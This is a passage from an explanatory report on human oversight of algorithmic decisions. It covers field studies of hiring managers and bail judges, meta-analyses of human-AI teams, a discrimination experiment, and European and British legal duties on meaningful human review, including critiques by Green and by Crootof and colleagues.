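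The managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar applicants. The test also lengthened stays less at locations with more exceptions. It lengthened them by 0.23 log points (about 26%) at a location with an average exception rate, compared with 0.09 (about 9%) at a location one standard deviation above the average.

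Managers might have had good reasons for exceptions that these averages don't show, such as unusually weak green applicants in a particular month. The researchers therefore looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and then hired in a later month. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer. Greens passed over for yellows stayed about 4% longer, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Managers did not seem to be trading length of stay for productivity either, since exceptions did not bring in noticeably more productive workers in the six firms that supplied figures for output per hour.

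The firms did not record job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicants had declined. This explanation is less likely because the result held when the researchers looked only at months with at least as many green applicants as vacancies. The differences between managers were also not randomly assigned. The managers rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had few opportunities to learn from their mistakes. A foreman who sees a new mechanic's work every day might make better exceptions.

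The 25% gain came from managers who had the test and were free to ignore it, compared with managers who had no test. The study therefore doesn't show that the firms should have removed the managers. The evidence suggests that firms would have gained more if the managers who overrode the test most often had done so less.

### Judges and risk scores

In many American courts, bail judges see a risk score before deciding whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at liberty. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed methods for measuring the accuracy of overrides when outcomes are visible only for some defendants. They found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when overriding it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random, as in Office B. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in accuracy and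 fairness.

NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary of the research, reports that the judges could see details of the current charges and factors such as the defendant's mental health, which the algorithm did not use. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones. Some of these overrides might reflect a different value judgement about how much risk is acceptable, rather than a mistake.

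*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial that compared a judge's bail decisions with and without a risk assessment. The assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a large language model would have made them less accurate. This result is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns only cases in which judges overrode an algorithm, because the trial covers all of a judge's decisions. The earlier finding therefore does not show that courts in general would do better without judges. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that much about how judges respond to them remains unknown.

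Two further studies suggest that pressure on judges alters their willingness to override algorithmic recommendations. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a decision that followed the recommendation is easier to defend if the defendant commits another crime.

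Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before the vote. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards. The rate of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges follow the algorithm more often without making their use of it noticeably more effective. This fits the experiments on accountability in which the effect depended on what people had to answer for.

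### When people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers decisions beyond hiring and bail. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium.

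| People with AI, compared with | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

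AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The first row is encouraging for an organisation that has to leave the decision to a person for legal or ethical reasons. An organisation that adds a reviewer to catch an AI system's errors should compare the combination with the AI alone. Where the AI was the better of the two, adding people reduced performance.

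In creation tasks, such as writing text or making an image, the combination did slightly better. This advantage could be due to chance, as there were only 34 results, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that creation mixes parts that need human insight with routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision tasks, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

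One experiment in their sample used the same set-up for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and her colleagues think people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

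A hypothetical example from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* helps explain why a better system is harder to review. A diagnostic tool is right in 90% of cases, and the doctor who checks it is right in 80%. If there are only two possible diagnoses and the doctor's mistakes are independent of the tool's, then out of 1,000 patients the tool will be right and the doctor wrong for about 180, and the reverse will be true for about 80. When they disagree, the doctor is right only 31% of the time. A doctor who overrides the tool at every disagreement will end up with 200 errors, compared with 100 for the tool alone. To improve on the tool, the doctor must be able to tell which 80 of the 260 disagreements are the tool's mistakes.

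The signal detection model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly implies that reviewers who are less accurate than the AI do better if they lean towards accepting its advice, but that leaning this way can harm the decisions of more accurate reviewers. Organisations can rely on this as long as they know how accurate their AI is. If a plant taught its operators to lean towards acceptance and then switched to a thicker coolant that made the AI less accurate, the operators would be more likely to accept its mistakes.

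Most of the experiments in the 2024 analysis predate the wide use of generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems with 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (−0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because few of the experiments had tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only four results from three such experiments, too few to draw a conclusion.

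AI agents carried out the update, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They acknowledge that early errors could affect every later stage. The link with divided tasks is also only an association, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. Still, it favours arrangements like the pump manufacturer's, where software looks for outliers and people work out what they mean, over those where a person repeats the software's whole decision.

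### Professionals and a discriminatory AI system

Organisations expect human reviewers to stop AI systems from discriminating, as well as to improve accuracy. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this expectation with 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Germany and Italy (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

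The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of applicants, and were paid according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done. About a third decided without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade.

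Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. They did not follow either closely. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But the advice still influenced them:

- Without AI, the professionals favoured women over men.
- With the fair system, this preference disappeared, but their bias over nationality did not.
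- With the generic system, they discriminated against women and against Italians.

Participants' own preferences affected their decisions as much with AI as without it. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic system, and that people also overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences.

Failure to notice the problem cannot easily explain this, since the researchers had told participants about it and displayed it on the screen. The incentives may explain part of it, because participants earned more if their applicant performed better but nothing extra for avoiding discrimination. The generic models were also somewhat more accurate, at about 91% compared with 85%, so anyone trying to maximise their earnings had little reason to resist them. An employer who rewards only performance creates the same conflict. However, the experiment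 cannot show how the professionals would have behaved if someone had asked them to prevent discrimination and checked whether they did.

The researchers also interviewed 13 participants and held small workshops with them. These professionals distinguished their own biases from those of their organisation and of society. They saw their role as representing their employer's perspective and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company's interests first. They wanted more guidance on when to override and complained that they seldom learnt how their decisions had turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) accordingly recommends training, clear guidelines and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

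Thirteen volunteers cannot represent the other 1,398 participants, and people may describe their motives inaccurately. Still, the interviews suggest that the experiment left out an important influence, the employer's wishes. Participants chose between strangers without an employer to consider, but those interviewed said that at work they would put their employer's wishes first. Results at work might therefore be better than in the experiment if the employer cared about discrimination, and worse if the employer preferred a certain kind of applicant.

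### Putting the organisation into the experiment

The same gap affects much of the evidence on human judgement. Vaccaro and her colleagues warn that the arrangements researchers choose to study may not resemble those in real workplaces. A participant who classifies birds for half an hour has no backlog, no supervisor and no colleague to ask. Case studies such as Herrmann and Pfeiffer's describe these working conditions but do not measure how accurate the decisions were. The disappointing averages could therefore mean that people add little to a good AI system, or that they do so only when nobody has organised their work properly. We cannot tell which explanation is right from either kind of study alone.

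The field studies help somewhat, because the hiring managers and judges worked in real organisations and the researchers could observe outcomes. Their results suggest that authority, experience and extra information are not enough for good judgement. The results for judges are also hard to explain by organisation alone, because one in ten made good overrides and the rest did not, though all of them worked in the same setting. Perhaps the successful judges had better habits that an organisation could teach, or perhaps they were better at judging people. The research on elections comes closest to testing working conditions, and there the changed condition affected what judges decided more than how well they decided.

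A benefit office could run a more direct test by randomly assigning some teams to explain only their overrides and others to explain acceptances as well. It would seed both groups' work with cases whose correct answers it knew. To detect a rise in the hit rate from 45% to 60%, it would need about 170 seeded errors in each group, or ten for each of 17 reviewers. It would need more if some teams were much better than others. A second trial could vary the number of files per day in the same way.

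The socio-technical account predicts different results for these two trials. Requiring reviewers to explain acceptances should mostly make them more willing to override, so hits and false alarms would both rise. Giving them more time should improve sensitivity, with more hits for the same number of false alarms. If extra time left sensitivity unchanged, the office would have good reason to spend the money on better software, or on finding out what information its reviewers lack.

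## Legal duties on organisations that rely on human oversight

A law can require that a person take part in a decision, or it can require the organisation to give that person what they need to judge it. An insurer can meet the first kind of requirement by employing a doctor to sign each denial. It has to organise the work differently if the law also requires the doctor to understand the software, have time for the file and be free to disagree. European and British laws contain both kinds of requirement, but few of them deal with time, targets or blame.

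### What the EU AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, splits responsibility for oversight between the provider that supplies an AI system and the deployer that uses it. The oversight rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. They would usually not cover software that predicts when a factory robot will need a new part.

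*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

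Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) analyse the legal implications of naming this psychological tendency in a statute. Awareness may not prevent the bias, since the students in Skitka's flight experiment overestimated how often their computer aid was wrong and still followed much of its bad advice.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". If a company uses software to rank job applicants, its recruiters would need to know the jobs, learn what the ranking measures and where it fails, and be able to invite a low-ranked applicant to interview without asking permission. Support could mean access to the full applications, a specialist to consult and enough time.

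The Act does not define support, and Article 26 does not limit caseloads, mention targets or protect overseers who disagree with the system. An insurer that set a target like the one for nH Predict could claim that its staff had full authority to depart from the prediction. A regulator would have to argue that staff lack the authority the Act requires if they risk their jobs by using it.

Article 26 also preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it implements the provider's oversight measures. Courts have not yet settled how far this freedom extends. A company might cite it to defend giving recruiters 20 seconds per application, and the regulator could reply that a company may choose how to carry out oversight but may not make it impossible.

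Article 26 also sets duties that concern the system as a whole. Deployers must monitor it, suspend its use if they have reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and tell workers and their representatives before using it in the workplace. They must keep its logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Six months would be too short for an outcome audit of a tool like Allegheny County's, which predicts events up to two years ahead.

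### New dates and missing guidance

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for employment and credit, is 2 December 2027. The law firm Garrigues gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The amendment left the sentence on competence, training, authority and support unchanged, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows.

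The Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk and on the Act's transparency duties, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. These can help a company find out whether Article 26 applies to it, but not how many applications a recruiter can reasonably check in a day. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting technical standards that cover human oversight. If a provider follows an EU-recognised standard, authorities presume its system meets the design requirements, including those in Article 14. This presumption does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26, so even a finished standard would leave deployers to decide much of how they organise oversight.

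McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that nobody specifies how companies should arrange this oversight or how it will be enforced. Hers is an opinion piece, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) raises a similar difficulty, arguing that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly check whether recruiters attended a course, but would need something like deliberately planted errors or a blind second review to find out whether they notice bad rankings.

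The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have met Article 26. But a chart cannot show whether the person assigned as overseer has the training, authority and support to do the job.

### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

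European data-protection authorities have long held that a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an organisation merely adds a clerk who approves whatever the computer produces. Green (2022) reports in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that their guidance requires oversight to be meaningful and not a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant information.

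The Court of Justice of the EU went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision.

The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not use these rights against SCHUFA, and the bank might not know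 how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The test is therefore how far the result depends on the score, not simply whether a bank employee was present. This is close to asking whether the employee exercised judgement. But the Court set no threshold for "strongly", and the rate at which staff agree with the score cannot be used to set one, because staff who study every file may follow the score as often as staff who open none.

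### The British and Dutch approaches

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new rules, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers may specify in regulations what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

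The Act also generally allows organisations to automate significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British lender now has less reason to employ a clerk only to satisfy the old rule. But people who receive a wrong decision have to object before anyone looks at it. Green criticises such rights because many people lack the knowledge or means to use them, and a remedy can come long after the harm.

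The ICO, the British regulator, warned organisations in its 2020 guidance that a decision still falls under Article 22 if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" it. Decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they have really assessed its output. The ICO put its guidance under review when the 2025 Act became law, but the test remains useful for a tool such as IPIC, whose recommendations officials must accept or reject.

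The Dutch data-protection authority paid more attention to the reviewer's circumstances in its draft guidance on meaningful human intervention, opened for consultation in March 2025. The authority asks organisations to examine the people involved, the design of the technology, the process and its governance, and it recognises that time pressure can affect a reviewer's decision. Neither regulator's guidance sets a number of minutes per case. A single number would probably not suit both a parking fine and a benefit claim, but an organisation could be asked to show how it chose its own.

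### Protection for overseers in platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 regulates the overseer's position more fully. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo, which use software to assign work, monitor it and sometimes suspend workers' accounts. Under Article 10, platforms must provide enough staff to oversee these systems effectively. The overseers must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise treat them badly for doing this job.

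For example, if an overseer at a delivery company reinstated 30 couriers whom the software had suspended for suspected fraud, a manager could not lawfully punish the overseer for disagreeing with the software too often. The protection may be hard to use, because an employer can usually name another reason for a dismissal. Even so, it gives overseers a legal safeguard that Article 26 of the AI Act does not.

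The directive also requires a human to decide whether to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review of these decisions. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If a platform finds that decisions have violated workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent this in future, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it.

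| | AI Act, Article 26 | GDPR, Article 22 | UK Act of 2025 | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, training and authority | Required | In guidance | In guidance | Required |
| Enough staff | Perhaps, as "support" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required |
| Protection from reprisal for overseers | None | None | None | Required |
| Right to human review for the person affected | Not in this article | For some automated decisions | For automated decisions | For decisions such as suspension |

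EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a EUobserver survey reported by the Hungarian news outlet 444 in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the directive. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft (*EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections*, 2026).

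The delay matters because a directive does not normally bind private companies until a country has turned it into national law. An overseer at a German platform cannot yet use Article 10 against the company, though an overseer in Italy should be able to. The Commission can take late countries to the Court of Justice, which can fine them. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay over the directive on whistleblowers.

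Countries can also transpose the directive differently. The Estonian government chose a minimal version, as dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026) reported in July. A ministry adviser explained that a person would have to take part in decisions to dismiss workers, block their accounts or limit their pay, and that workers could demand a review if no one had. Poland's draft goes beyond the minimum, according to The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), but the main additions it describes concern employment status and reporting. For overseers, it will matter most whether national authorities enforce the rules on staffing and reprisals as well as the simpler rule that a human must decide.

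### Green's case against requiring human oversight

Ben Green thinks that lawmakers rely on human oversight for protection it cannot give, so better enforcement would not satisfy him. He surveyed 41 laws, proposed laws and policy documents from around the world on government algorithms. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular result, so his criticism concerns humans in the loop more than people who monitor a system over time.

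Twenty of the 41 documents restrict solely automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Another 14 emphasise the human's discretion to depart from the algorithm. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight, which they associate with a human who can disagree with the algorithm, understands it and considers all relevant information instead of relying on its advice.

Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies expect of them. Research shows that people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. Explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust the output more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to check. Green acknowledges that the call workers in Allegheny County corrected many errors, but regards this as an exception.

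He therefore objects to regulators' suspicion of reviewers who nearly always agree with the algorithm. If an agency responds by encouraging more overrides, its decisions may get worse. He thinks an algorithm that needs many corrections should be improved or withdrawn. His objection to using the override rate as a target is sound, but a regulator can still treat constant agreement as a reason to investigate.

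Green also argues that requiring human oversight legitimises faulty tools. Agencies can praise an algorithm for being more objective than their staff and, when someone criticises it, point out that staff make the final decision. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a false match by a facial recognition system. The system's vendors blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the officers less responsible than the chief and the vendors, who had decided to put such a system into use.

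His other main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, and there is no reason to use one that never does. The court could answer that a score may influence a sentence without determining it, but that would not explain why it treated the score's supposed lack of effect as a reason to uphold the sentence.

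### Two stages of institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require an agency to justify a high-stakes algorithm before using it. He does not want governments to let algorithms decide alone.

In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether the algorithm is suitable. Some uses would be forbidden however accurate the algorithm was, and Green suggests police facial recognition as an example. For other uses, suitability depends on how much the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. An algorithm counts as trustworthy only if it is open to inspection and has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness.

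| | Less trustworthy algorithm | More trustworthy algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Little need for discretion | People decide; the algorithm has a role only if research shows a benefit | The algorithm mainly or entirely decides |
| Great need for discretion | People decide without the algorithm | People decide; the algorithm has a role only if research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions and that people can perform the planned oversight. Green recommends experiments first with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and then with the professionals who would use the tool. The agency would keep monitoring the tool after introducing it, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

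In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and needs approval from the public or an elected body. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to explain any new surveillance technology to the city council. The council discusses the proposal at a public meeting and then accepts or rejects it.

This puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the tool, but a tool could pass the experiments and then fail in an office where each reviewer handles ten times as many cases. The experiments would have to reproduce the intended caseload, targets and rules for overriding, or the agency would have to promise to maintain the conditions under which its staff had succeeded. Green's second stage also fits public bodies better than private ones, since no elected council approves a bank's credit scoring.

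### Naming what the human is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, share Green's concern about careless requirements for a human in the loop but take no general position for or against having one. They criticise what they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they notice a weakness in an algorithm, add a human who seems to have the matching strength, and overlook the new problems that the combination creates.

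A 2017 accident on the destroyer *USS John S. McCain* illustrates such problems. The captain switched an error-prone navigation system to manual mode, not knowing that this removed safeguards against accidentally transferring steering between stations. The notice showing which station was steering was so small that neither helmsman realised the wrong station had control. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The US Navy charged the captain with homicide and then paid for a modified version of the same system on its other destroyers.

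Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what the human is supposed to do. They list nine roles: correcting errors, keeping the system safe in an emergency, giving reasons for decisions, protecting the dignity of those affected, taking responsibility, standing in for other people or human values, slowing the process down, preserving jobs, and linking users with the system.

Each role requires different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while someone who explains decisions only needs to understand them. An employee who is there only to take the blame needs no power, though organisations are unlikely to admit to this arrangement. Regulators could require companies to state which role a person has and penalise false statements. Chiodo and colleagues similarly want the law to distinguish between arrangements and assign responsibility accordingly, so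 that people are not blamed for failures they could not prevent.

Naming the human's role also changes how to judge the result. In Michigan, an automated system accused people of unemployment fraud, and a later audit found that 93% of its accusations were wrong. Where a human had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. If the two sets of cases were similar, the reviewers prevented many false accusations but still failed badly as a check on errors. A sentencing judge may have a different purpose, because people may want a human to hear them and take responsibility for the sentence even if an algorithm would predict reoffending slightly better. Green's evidence on accuracy is a strong objection to the reviewers' role in Michigan but a weaker one to the judge's.

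Crootof and colleagues also want the law to regulate the whole human-machine system, as American law already does in part for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Their negative example is the 2021 draft of the AI Act, whose oversight rules, they say, seem to mix the aims of correcting errors and protecting dignity. In ECGI's *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”*, the law professor Talia Gillis makes a related criticism of the draft, arguing that lawmakers require a human to decide but then test the algorithm as if it decided alone. A mathematical model she developed with two colleagues shows that hiding a protected characteristic such as gender from an algorithm can increase disparities in the final decisions if the human is biased.

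Regulating whole systems is expensive, and Crootof and colleagues concede that the cost is easier to justify where a failure can kill people. Article 26 of the final AI Act moves towards regulating whole systems by covering the people who use a system as well as the system itself, but the Act still does not require deployers to state the human's role.

### Would better working conditions answer Green?

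Many of the studies behind Green's argument tested people without the time, training or colleagues that a good organisation would provide. He accepts that improved oversight might work better, but says how much better is an open empirical question. He wants researchers to test measures such as training and requiring people to justify overrides in writing. The experience of Polish job centres suggests that written justifications could make oversight worse by discouraging good overrides along with bad ones.

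Green gives three reasons to doubt that such measures would be enough. One is Bainbridge's irony. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check it. Better conditions can overcome this problem where reviewers have information the tool lacks, as the call workers in Allegheny County did. But where reviewers see only the same data as a more accurate system, extra time may not help much.

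He also points out that policies ask for both consistent rules and individual discretion. Giving reviewers more time or training does not settle which should prevail. A law that specified the reviewer's role, as Crootof and colleagues suggest, could settle this for a particular decision. For example, it could require benefit officers to correct factual mistakes but apply the same income limit to everyone.

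Green's remaining reason is that even perfect reviewers cannot make an unjust tool acceptable. They would apply it more accurately, and critics would find it harder to argue against using it at all. Better working conditions for reviewers do not answer this objection, because it concerns the decision to adopt the tool.

If the law requires only that a human make the decision, an agency can blame that person when the decision is wrong. A law that also requires enough staff, training and protection from reprisal lets investigators ask whether managers provided them. In Detroit, such a law would have directed attention to the police chief's choices as well as the officers' mistakes. But the duties have to be specific enough to enforce, because a vague duty to provide "support" lets managers point to a training course and still blame the reviewer.

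Green would still want evidence that oversight works before an agency relies on it, which the European rules do not require. Article 27 of the AI Act comes closest, because it requires public bodies and some companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe the planned human oversight, but it need not show that reviewers can find the system's mistakes.
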